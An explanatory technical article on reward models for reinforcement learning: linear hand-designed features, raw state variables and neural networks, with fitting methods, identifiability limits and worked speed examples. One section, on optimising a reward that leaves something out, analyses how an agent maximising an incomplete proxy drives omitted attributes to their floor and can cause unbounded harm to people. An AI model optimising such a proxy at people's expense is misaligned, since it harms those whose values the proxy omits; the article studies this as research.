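# Linear and neural reward models: hand-designed features, raw state variables and neural networks compared

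## What a reward model is and the three forms it can take

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number attached to each situation the agent reaches, and usually a person writes the rule that produces it. A reward model replaces that rule with a function that scores states, trajectories or responses, and whose parameters are fitted to human input. Someone must choose the function's mathematical form, or parameterisation, before fitting it, and that choice determines which rewards the model can express. Most reward models take one of three forms: a weighted sum of features that a designer wrote, a weighted sum of the raw variables that describe the state, or a neural network.

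### Why learn a reward

Highway driving shows why it is hard to write a reward by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists what a driver trades off, including keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the curb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Any driver could list these factors, but a reward function also needs their exact relative weights. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive, they did not believe they could state those weights with confidence. They report that in practice engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

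For other tasks, designers don't even have a list of relevant features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward for these tasks has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but nobody knows which function. A designer can write a rough approximation, but an agent that optimises it will often score well without doing what the designer wanted.

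So people supply evidence about the reward instead, mostly through demonstrations or preference comparisons. In a demonstration, a person does the task, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain the behaviour. In a preference comparison, a person watches two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Comparisons also work where nobody can demonstrate the task, for instance with a robot that has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. They take little time, too. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired compared clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds on average to answer, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

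### State, trajectory and return

A state $s$ is a vector of numbers that describe the situation at one moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. These numbers are the raw state variables. In each state the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a next state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a finite stretch of a trajectory.

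The return of a trajectory or segment is the sum of its rewards:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t)$$

Here $r(s_t)$ is the reward of the state at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less when $\gamma < 1$, and all steps count equally when $\gamma = 1$, the usual choice for short clips. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Many papers let the reward depend on the action and the next state as well as on $s$. This changes the fitting little, but it affects what we can infer from the data.

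### From human input to a likelihood

To fit a reward one needs a formula for how probable a given human choice is if the reward is $r$. For comparisons the standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \sigma\big(G(A) - G(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$A \succ B$ means that the person prefers segment $A$ to segment $B$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in returns into a probability. Equal returns give 50%. If $A$'s return is higher by 1, the person picks $A$ 73% of the time; if it is higher by 2, 88%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

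Fitting then means searching for the parameters that make the recorded answers most probable, or, equivalently, that minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \Big[\mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\log P(B \succ A)\Big]$$

where the sum runs over all the answers and $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose $A$, 0 if the person chose $B$, and ½ for a tie.

The formula rests on an assumption about people that is not entirely safe. It implies that raters almost never make mistakes when the gap in return is large, but real raters sometimes do, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) raise a deeper objection in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another shows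 a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost no reward so far, so summed reward favours its clip, but most people would presumably choose the other. They propose scoring a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones, and this predicted human choices better in the grid-world delivery task they tested. Nearly all the recent work they surveyed nonetheless assumed summed reward.

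For demonstrations the usual counterpart is the maximum-entropy likelihood, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{G(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{G(\tau')}$$

The partition function $Z$ sums over every trajectory $\tau'$ that the person could have taken from the same start, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A trajectory whose return is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The model is called "maximum entropy" because many distributions over trajectories match the demonstrator's average features, and the formula picks the one with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond the match. If three routes lead from one place to another and all have the same return, each gets a probability of one third. A model that applies the exponential rule separately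 at each junction can instead give one route a half and the other two a quarter each, because those two share their first road.

The formula is exact only when the outcomes of actions are deterministic. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied it by the transition probabilities, an approximation that holds if the randomness has little effect on how people behave.

The maximum-entropy formula becomes Bradley–Terry when there are only two possible trajectories. Demonstrations take more computation than comparisons because the denominator has a term for every possible trajectory instead of just two, and the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them all by using a recursive calculation that sweeps backwards from the end states and then forwards from the start. They applied the model to taxi routes on a map of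 Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments, though for speed they also limited the alternatives to a class of reasonably good routes.

### The three forms

Neither formula depends on how $r$ is computed, so researchers can vary the form of the reward separately, and they still do. For example, *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the maximum-entropy likelihood but replaces the weighted sum inside it with a measure of distance between a state's features and the learned parameters.

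The oldest of the three common forms is linear in hand-designed features:

$$r(s) = w \cdot \varphi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, \varphi_i(s)$$

A person writes the formula for each feature $\varphi_i$, and the data determine only the weights $w_i$. Abbeel and Ng suggest that in driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another and a second whether it is in the middle lane. A feature can be any function of the state, such as a distance, a product or a yes/no test, so the reward is linear in the weights but need not be linear in the state. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists the work of Abbeel and Ng, and that of Ziebart and colleagues, among the early examples of this type.

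The form that is linear in raw state variables leaves out the designer's formulas:

$$r(s) = w \cdot s$$

There is one weight for position, one for heading, one for speed, and nothing else.

A neural reward model has the form

$$r(s) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $f_\theta$ is a neural network and $\theta$ stands for all of its internal weights, often a very large number of them. The network receives the raw variables, or the pixels of a video frame, and its hidden layers learn whatever intermediate quantities help to predict the human choices. Christiano and colleagues used such networks for Atari games without any hand-written features. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, draw the main line in the field between linear and non-linear rewards, with deep networks as the recent non-linear choice.

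That line puts the two linear forms on the same side, and rightly, since one fitting procedure serves both. Write $F(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \varphi(s_t)$ for the feature totals of a trajectory. Because the reward is a weighted sum, so is the return: $G(\tau) = w \cdot F(\tau)$. The Bradley–Terry model then reads

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w \cdot [F(A) - F(B)]\big)$$

which is ordinary logistic regression, without an intercept, on the difference between two lists of totals. Each time the person picks $A$, the gradient moves $w$ in the direction $F(A) - F(B)$, by an amount proportional to $1 - P(A \succ B)$, so an answer that the model already expected hardly moves the weights. With demonstrations the gradient is the average feature totals of the demonstrator minus the totals that the current weights would lead one to expect, and fitting stops when the two agree. Now replace $\varphi(s)$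 with $s$ throughout. Nothing in the procedure changes, because $w \cdot s$ is simply the case $\varphi(s) = s$. In both cases the loss for comparisons is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. All the difference between the two lies in the inputs.

The neural form also overlaps with the other two. A typical network ends in a single linear output, $f_\theta(s) = v \cdot h(s) + b$, where $h(s)$ is the vector that the hidden layers compute, $v$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Without the hidden layers, the model is $v \cdot s + b$, the raw linear form plus a constant. With frozen hidden layers, it is a linear model whose features came from training instead of from a designer. This arrangement matters for the reward models of language models. A network differs in kind from a linear model only when its hidden layers are trained along with the output.

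A reward model can also be a table with a separate number for every state. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on the problem, covers both tables on small state spaces and linear rewards. A table is itself a linear model with one yes/no feature per state, but a rating of one state doesn't help it estimate the reward of any other.

### What the data leave open

Choosing a form would matter less if enough data could single out the true reward. They rarely can.

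Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every state adds $cT$ to the return of every $T$-step clip (with $\gamma = 1$). The difference between the returns of any two such clips stays the same, and so does the Bradley–Terry probability that one is preferred to the other. Behaviour also stays the same if all trajectories have the same length, so Christiano and colleagues could shift their learned rewards to an average of zero without losing anything. Knox and colleagues show that the constant can change behaviour when lengths vary. For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal and the episode ends. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal for ever. Both rewards predict the same preferences between clips of equal length, so those comparisons can't show which one is right. Knox and colleagues report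 that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments.

Rescaling is a milder case, because multiplying the reward by a positive number changes every return in proportion and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Whether the scale can be inferred from the data depends on the noise in people's answers. If a person never errs, their answers show only which segment is better. Under Bradley–Terry, doubling the reward raises the probability of a choice from 73% to 88%, which appears to provide evidence about scale, but only because the formula fixes the noise level in advance. A more general version is $\sigma(\beta[G(A) - G(B)])$, where a larger $\beta$ means a more consistent person. Doubling $r$ and halving $\beta$ leaves the predictions of this version unchanged.

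Shifting and scaling are not the only changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that one can also add $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each move from $s$ to $s'$, for any function $\Phi$ of the state. This is called potential-based shaping. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, and in a task that never ends only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every trajectory from that start. A constant shift is the special case where $\Phi$ is $-c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere, which adds exactly $c$ to each step. In tasks that end, however, shaping requires $\Phi$ to be zero in the terminal states. A nonzero constant cannot meet that condition, so a constant shift can change the optimal policy in those tasks. A reward that depends only on the current state leaves much less room for shaping, because the added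 term also depends on the next state.

How much ambiguity remains depends on the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses an ideal case with unlimited data and people who behave exactly as the model assumes. If people could compare every possible pair of segments, including segments of unequal length, with logistic noise of a known level, their answers would determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Neither comparisons of complete trajectories nor demonstrations can distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping.

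The reward is even harder to identify when we assume the demonstrator is optimal. Ziebart and colleagues note that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that infinitely many rewards could explain an expert's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we generally can't learn both a person's reward and their way of choosing from the same behaviour, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from this result. For example, someone who always drives the long way home may enjoy the road, or may not know the short cut.

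For many purposes, some of this ambiguity is harmless, because rewards that lead to the same behaviour are equally good. It causes harm when the agent meets states that the data did not cover. Skalse and colleagues observe that the learned reward in those states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to extend the data in one way rather than another. Much of that bias comes from the form of the reward model.

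### A car at three speeds

A very small data set is enough to set the three forms apart. Take a car whose state has a single raw variable, its speed $s$. A person sees pairs of one-step clips that differ only in speed, so that the return of each clip is just $r(s)$, and gives two answers. The person prefers the car at speed 1.0 to the car at 1.5, and also prefers it at 1.0 to the car at 0.5:

$$1.0 \succ 1.5, \qquad 1.0 \succ 0.5$$

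## Rewards that are linear in hand-designed features

Suppose a designer guesses that people like a moderate speed and writes a single feature, $\varphi(s) = -(s-1)^2$. Its value is 0 at speed 1.0 and −0.25 at both 0.5 and 1.5, so in each comparison it is 0.25 higher for the speed the person chose. The reward is $w\,\varphi(s)$, and the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a probability of $\sigma(0.25w)$. Any positive weight agrees with both answers, but a larger weight always fits them better, so fitting these two answers alone would push $w$ towards infinity.

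People are rarely that consistent, and their inconsistency sets the scale. Say the person answers ten comparisons of this kind and agrees with the feature in eight. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share:

$$\sigma(0.25\,w) = 0.8 \;\Rightarrow\; 0.25\,w = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \;\Rightarrow\; w = 4\ln 4 \approx 5.5$$

This reward also applies to speeds that none of the questions covered. It predicts that the person would pick speed 1 over speed 2 in 99.6% of cases, and 0.9 over 1.2 in 54%. Ten answers alone can't support such exact predictions, which also depend on the designer's formula.

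### Fitting weights to comparisons

With several features, fitting is a logistic regression on the differences between the clips' feature totals, and each answer is evidence about the features' relative weights. Suppose the features are metres travelled and near misses, and clip $A$ has 30 more metres and two more near misses than clip $B$. The difference is $(30, 2)$. If the person picks $B$, that is evidence that $30w_1 + 2w_2 < 0$, which means that one near miss lowers the reward by more than 15 metres of progress raises it.

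A single best set of weights hides how uncertain those weights are. The Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over all weight vectors and updates it with every answer:

$$p(w \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; p(w) \prod_j \sigma(w \cdot x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the chosen clip's features minus the rejected clip's features in answer $j$. Each answer makes the weights on one side of a plane through the origin of the weight space less likely. Asking a question wastes the person's time if nearly all the weights that are still plausible predict the same answer, so it helps to choose the questions carefully.

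Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose the question that removes the most volume from the distribution. For each candidate pair of clips, the program calculates how much probability each of the two possible answers would remove, and it looks for the pair for which the smaller amount is largest. It synthesises the clips instead of taking them from a library. In simulated driving, the method converged on the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not synthesise the clips.

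The volume criterion gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical clips, even though the answer carries no information. Each answer has a probability of ½ under every weight vector, so either one removes half of the distribution. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) makes the broader point that questions chosen only to reduce uncertainty can be very hard for people to answer. It instead uses information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the weights, so identical clips score zero.

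*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) focuses its questions on features whose weights the earlier teaching did not determine. For example, a robot that has only watched people work at an empty table has learned nothing about how far to stay from a glass. The method builds on earlier work that detects such features from statistical patterns in the teaching data. The method corrects the distribution over weights to account for these features and directs the person's attention to them in the questions.

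### Fitting weights to demonstrations

A demonstration contains no rejected alternative, so the fitting procedure has to supply one. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell compare the expert's action with the other actions available in the same state. Suppose we know the expert's whole policy, and label the actions so that the expert always takes $a_1$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

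$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

where $R$ lists the reward of every state and $P_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the discounted reward that the expert will collect from each state onwards. The condition therefore means that $a_1$ leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

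These inequalities are linear in $R$, and a reward of zero satisfies all of them. Ng and Russell therefore look for the reward that separates the expert's policy most clearly from the alternatives. They also penalise the size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are nonzero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. In continuous state spaces, which have too many constraints to write down, the method samples the constraints, makes the reward a weighted sum of features, and penalises violations instead of forbidding them, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024).

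Abbeel and Ng compare whole policies instead of single actions. They define the feature expectations of a policy $\pi$ as the discounted feature totals it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \varphi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

Because the reward is linear, the policy's expected return is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so a policy's $k$ feature expectations settle how good it is under every possible $w$. The algorithm uses this as follows:

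1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with $\lVert w \rVert_2 \le 1$, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. Stop if $t$ is below a small tolerance $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

At the end, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. If the true weights $w^*$ have length at most 1, the mixture's return differs from the expert's by at most $\lVert w^* \rVert \cdot \epsilon \le \epsilon$. This bound holds for any such $w^*$, so the agent can match the expert's return to within $\epsilon$ even if the true weights are never identified.

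Abbeel and Ng tested this on a simulated highway with 15 features. Five described the car's position across the road, including off-road on either side, and ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. For the careful style, the learned weights were −0.077 on collisions and −0.044 on driving off the road to the left. The weight on the right lane was 0.032, and the weights on the other two lanes were about 0.008 each. For a style of hitting as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was 0.234. These weights fit the driving styles, but Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

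In the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, the alternative to the demonstration is every possible trajectory, weighted by its probability. The log-likelihood of one demonstration is $w \cdot F(\tau) - \log Z(w)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_w \log P(\tau) = F(\tau) - \sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,F(\tau') = F(\tau) - \sum_s D_s\,\varphi(s)$$

where $D_s$ is the number of times the learner expects to visit state $s$ under the current weights (taking $\gamma = 1$). If the expert spends 8 miles of an average trip on motorways and the current weights predict 5, the weight on motorway miles goes up. Each update needs new values of $D_s$, which the backward and forward sweeps provide.

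On the Pittsburgh taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues described each route with 22 counts, covering miles by road type, speed class and number of lanes, and turns of each kind. They predicted the routes of 7,403 held-out trips. In 53% of those trips, the predicted route shared at least 90% of its distance with the driver's. The figure was 43% for a model that minimised travel time, and 47% and 51% for two other IRL methods. The learned weights therefore improved prediction, but nearly half of the predicted routes still fell short of 90% overlap. The 22 features don't include the traffic at the time, which may explain some of these mismatches. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey later refined the method into maximum causal entropy IRL, which handles random transitions properly. According to Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it had become the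 most popular formulation of IRL.

### How features fail

All of these procedures take the features as given. If the designer in the car example had centred the feature on 1.3 instead of 1, it would be $\varphi(s) = -(s-1.3)^2$, which equals −0.09 at speed 1.0, −0.04 at 1.5 and −0.64 at 0.5. The feature is then 0.05 lower at the person's choice of 1.0 than at 1.5, and 0.55 higher than at 0.5. A positive weight contradicts the person's first answer and a negative weight contradicts the second, so no weight satisfies both. Any centre between 0.75 and 1.25 would have worked, so the model fails because of one wrong constant, even though the designer chose the right variable and the right kind of curve.

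A more flexible set of features can correct a wrong functional form, but more data can't. If the designer supplies $s$ and $s^2$ separately, the reward $w_1 s + w_2 s^2$ with negative $w_2$ peaks at $-w_1/(2w_2)$, so the answers determine where the peak is, but there is a second weight to learn. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a wrong functional form in a reward that a language model wrote for a simulated walking task. The model picked the right quantities (forward velocity, uprightness and torso height) but combined them so that walking faster than 1 m/s lowered the reward, although the task sets no such limit.

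How a missing feature distorts the fitted reward depends on the data. Suppose people also care about the gap to the car ahead, which the designer left out. If the gap varies independently of speed across the clips, its influence looks like noise, and the fitted weight on speed shrinks. If the faster cars in the clips also tend to follow more closely, the fit attributes people's dislike of small gaps to speed. The fitted reward may then predict the recorded answers well, yet make the car drive very slowly on an empty road.

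Redundant features cause the opposite problem. If two features always have the same value in the data, only the sum of their weights matters, so weights of 5 and 0 fit exactly as well as 50 and −45. The choice between them matters only when the agent reaches a state where the two features differ. For example, the distances to the left and right kerbs carry the same information on a straight road of constant width, but not where the road widens.

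Most methods limit the size of the weights, so a feature's scale affects which rewards are possible. Without a limit, scale wouldn't matter, because multiplying a feature by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 leaves the reward unchanged. Abbeel and Ng keep the length of the weight vector at or below 1, as does *Asking Smarter Questions*. Under this limit, if the designer measures the car's speed in km/h instead of m/s, the squared-speed feature becomes about 13 times as large, and the same weight has 13 times the effect. Abbeel and Ng assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

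### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

A reward with a missing feature may predict people's choices tolerably well and still be a bad objective to optimise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case with a model in which $L$ attributes describe the world and a person's utility $U$ rises strictly with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises strictly with each attribute. Once $C(s) = 0$, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent receives a proxy utility that depends on fewer than $L$ attributes and rises with each one it includes, and the agent keeps increasing this proxy as far as the constraint allows. A linear reward with positive weights and a missing feature is such a proxy, and so is a neural network that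 lacks the same input, provided its output rises with each input it has.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its floor, the agent could lower it a little, use the room this frees to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher.

How much utility this loses depends on the floor, the lowest value an attribute can take. In one of their examples, utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares may add up to at most 100. The best state has all four at 5, for a utility of 20. An agent that maximises the sum of just two raises each to about 7.07 and leaves the others at the floor. If the floor is zero, the person's utility is about 14.1, which is worse than 20 but not catastrophic.

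Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions to prove unlimited harm. First, for every level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be closed and bounded, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This first condition holds, for example, when each attribute is worth less and less relative to its cost as it grows, given some conditions on the shape of $U$ and $C$. Second, the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough. Then, for any level $u$, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually brings utility to $u$ or below, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whichever optimisation algorithm is used.

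The theorem describes where the process ends, but utility can rise before it falls, as it does in the four-attribute example. Abbeel and Ng also have a more reassuring result. If the true reward is $w^* \cdot \varphi(s)$ plus a residual that the features miss, their agent falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest residual in any state. This is compatible with the theorem because, in the cases where the theorem applies, the omitted attribute can fall so low that the residual has no useful bound.

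Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every omitted attribute constant, which makes gains in a suitably chosen proxy real gains, but this is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The second is for the person to keep revising the proxy, each time including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources needed to increase them. This guarantees improvement as long as the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which a catastrophic proxy can still exist.

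### Noticing that the features are wrong

A Bayesian learner does not detect a missing feature by itself. It spreads probability over the weights it can express, and that probability always sums to one, even if every candidate explains the data badly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) criticizes methods that track uncertainty about the objective for estimating which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

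In the car example, a learner could check the feature by comparing the model's predictions with the person's answers. Suppose the person answers each of the two comparisons ten times and picks speed 1.0 eight times in each. With the feature centred on 1, a weight of 5.5 predicts 80% for both. With the centre at 1.3, the best weight is about 2.2, which predicts 77% for one comparison and 47% for the other. A thousand more answers in the same proportions would not bring the 47% closer to the observed 80%, because more answers average out noise but don't correct an error in the feature.

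The 2020 work builds a check of this kind into the robot's learning. The robot estimates how well its hypothesis space can explain what the person has just done, and uses this "situational confidence" to decide how to use the input. Suppose a robot arm has features for the length of its path and the height of its hand, and a person pushes the arm sideways, away from a laptop. No weighting of these features explains the push. A robot that assumed its features were complete would change one of the weights anyway, and would then move at the wrong height. A robot with low confidence can leave the weights mostly unchanged. The experiments used an arm with seven degrees of freedom and covered both demonstrations and physical corrections. The robot can infer from low confidence that something is missing, but not what, so a person still has to supply the feature or teach it to the robot.

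### How people and language models design features now

Designers have mostly found features by trial and error. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, set out a procedure that a non-expert could follow. The designer lists everything the task should achieve and asks why each item matters. For example, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks are both ways of saving time, so "minimise time" replaces them. The designer then chooses a measurable quantity for each remaining objective, such as trip duration in seconds for time or peak acceleration for collisions.

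This usually produces more variables than the reward needs. Shi and Knox draw a graph of which variables cause which and give each variable a penalty for selecting it. A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. Finding the selection that covers everything with the lowest total penalty is a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. This step removes redundant features, but it may introduce another problem, because it lets the designer reward the causes of an outcome instead of the outcome itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which a proxy gives a small reward to an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. The best policy under that proxy stays at the instrumental goal instead of moving on.

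Shi and Knox then combine the selected variables linearly. Following Ng and Russell, they argue that a linear form keeps the computation feasible and is generally sufficient, since any nonlinearity can go into the features. They add that people can interpret a linear reward, and that their method of fitting the weights makes sense only for a linear reward. They are right that a linear form is generally sufficient, but it leaves all the nonlinearity to whoever writes the features, and the car with its centre at 1.3 shows how small that person's errors must be.

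The procedure fits the weights by tracking the region of all weight vectors consistent with the answers so far. It finds a centre of that region, then constructs two imaginary trajectories whose feature difference defines a plane through the centre. The person's answer rules out all the weights on one side of the plane. For $n$ features, the number of questions grows as $n \log \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is $n$ times the size of the initial region divided by the error the designer will accept. Because every question cuts through the remaining region, no answer can contradict earlier ones, which Shi and Knox count as an advantage. But if the person makes one mistake, the true weights are permanently excluded from the region, and no later conflict will reveal the error. The framework comes with proofs but no experiments.

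Language models can do some of this work. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes systems that give a language model a goal and some information about the environment and have it write the reward function as code. For rewards that score text, the features may instead be the criteria in a written rubric. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) has language models write only the features, and fits the weights to judgments about which of two imagined outcomes is better. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and their structured conversation produces a small set of Python functions, each with an estimated range. For pandemic policy, these functions might compute the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the current rules. The program then creates pairs of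 outcomes by drawing feature totals at random from the ranges. The outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, to keep the comparison manageable.

They scored each learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 simulated trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. One task was to give insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, with a true reward that put health risks first. When a language model wrote the entire reward from a realistic description of the objective, the reward scored 0.27. The score was 0.85 when a language model used the same description to answer the comparisons and the program fitted the weights. Writing the reward directly from a far more detailed description gave a score of only 0.21. On one version of a traffic-control task, the comparison method did worse than direct prompting from the realistic description, and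 neither approach scored above 0.3 with either description.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also skipped the feature-writing stage and used the environment's own variables as features. In the insulin task, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one true reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 for the other. They attribute the drop to the many irrelevant variables, which the question-choosing step focuses on because the answers so far reveal little about their weights. The result therefore reflects the choice of questions as well as what each set of features can express. They generated the labels in this test with a formula fitted to the true reward's ranking of the same trajectories they used for scoring, which may inflate the absolute scores.

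None of these experiments used comparisons answered by people. Some of the imagined outcomes could never happen, such as a combination of infections and restrictions that no epidemic would produce. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge such outcomes sensibly.

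## Rewards that are linear in raw state variables

For the car, this form is $r(s) = w s$. The designer doesn't have to guess that people like a moderate speed, or which speed they like. In general, the designer takes the state vector as the simulator or robot records it and fits one weight per variable, so no feature can have a wrong constant in its formula. The model is also small, and fitting it to comparisons is still a convex problem. The insulin simulator that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used describes its state with 96 numbers, so a raw linear reward has 96 weights. A neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the size they chose for two of their comparison methods, would have 10,433 parameters on the same input.

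The best available weights may still be bad ones. The defence of linear rewards by Shi and Knox doesn't apply here, because there are no designed features to absorb the nonlinearity. Their fitting procedure even requires non-negative weights by default, which assumes that more of every variable is better. Raw speed doesn't fit that assumption, because the person in the car example wants more of it below 1 and less of it above. The two answers lead to a contradiction:

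$$1.0\,w > 1.5\,w \;\Rightarrow\; w < 0, \qquad\qquad 1.0\,w > 0.5\,w \;\Rightarrow\; w > 0$$

If the person answers both questions equally often and equally consistently, the Bradley–Terry fit gives $w = 0$ and predicts 50% for every pair of speeds, even though the person cares about speed.

An uneven mix of questions gives a worse result. Suppose the person compares a speed of 1.0 with 1.5 thirty times and with 0.5 ten times, and prefers 1.0 in 80% of each. The slower car then wins 24 + 2 = 26 of the 40 comparisons, and the fit gives $w = -2\ln(0.65/0.35) \approx -1.24$. An agent that maximises this reward stands still. If the person had instead compared 1.0 with 0.5 thirty times and with 1.5 ten times, with the same preferences, the weight would be +1.24 and the agent would drive as fast as it could.

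### Constant slopes

When a reward is linear in the raw state variables, $r(s) = w \cdot s$, each one-unit increase in $s_i$ changes the reward by $w_i$, whatever the values of $s_i$ and the other variables. If each variable can range freely between two limits, the reward is highest when every positively weighted variable is at its upper limit and every negatively weighted one is at its lower limit. A linear reward therefore cannot make an intermediate value of any variable the unique best.

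*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) showed this on a real robot arm that played a kind of mini-golf. Ten people each gave eight targets distinct scores from 2 to 9, which the robot did not know, and then compared pairs of shots. The reward depended on shot speed and angle, which are control inputs rather than state variables, but the geometry is the same. A linear reward could only increase or decrease steadily with speed and with angle, so its best shot always lay near a corner of the reachable area, and targets in the middle could never score highest. The alternative was a Gaussian process, a nonlinear model that estimates the reward of a shot from the rewards of similar shots.

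After 15 well-chosen questions each, the linear model predicted 62% of held-out answers and the Gaussian process 74%. People then rated each model's best shot from 1 to 9, giving the linear model's an average of 3.4 and the Gaussian process's 6.9. A Gaussian process trained on randomly chosen questions matched the linear model's 62% accuracy, but its best shot averaged 5.1. The sample was small, at ten people. The linear model occasionally did well, when a person's favourite target was near the edge.

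Constant slopes also prevent a linear reward from capturing variation over time. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is $w \cdot \sum_t s_t$, which depends only on the total of each variable. A car that holds speed 1.0 and a car that alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 have the same total, so they get the same return under every $w$, even though a passenger would notice the difference.

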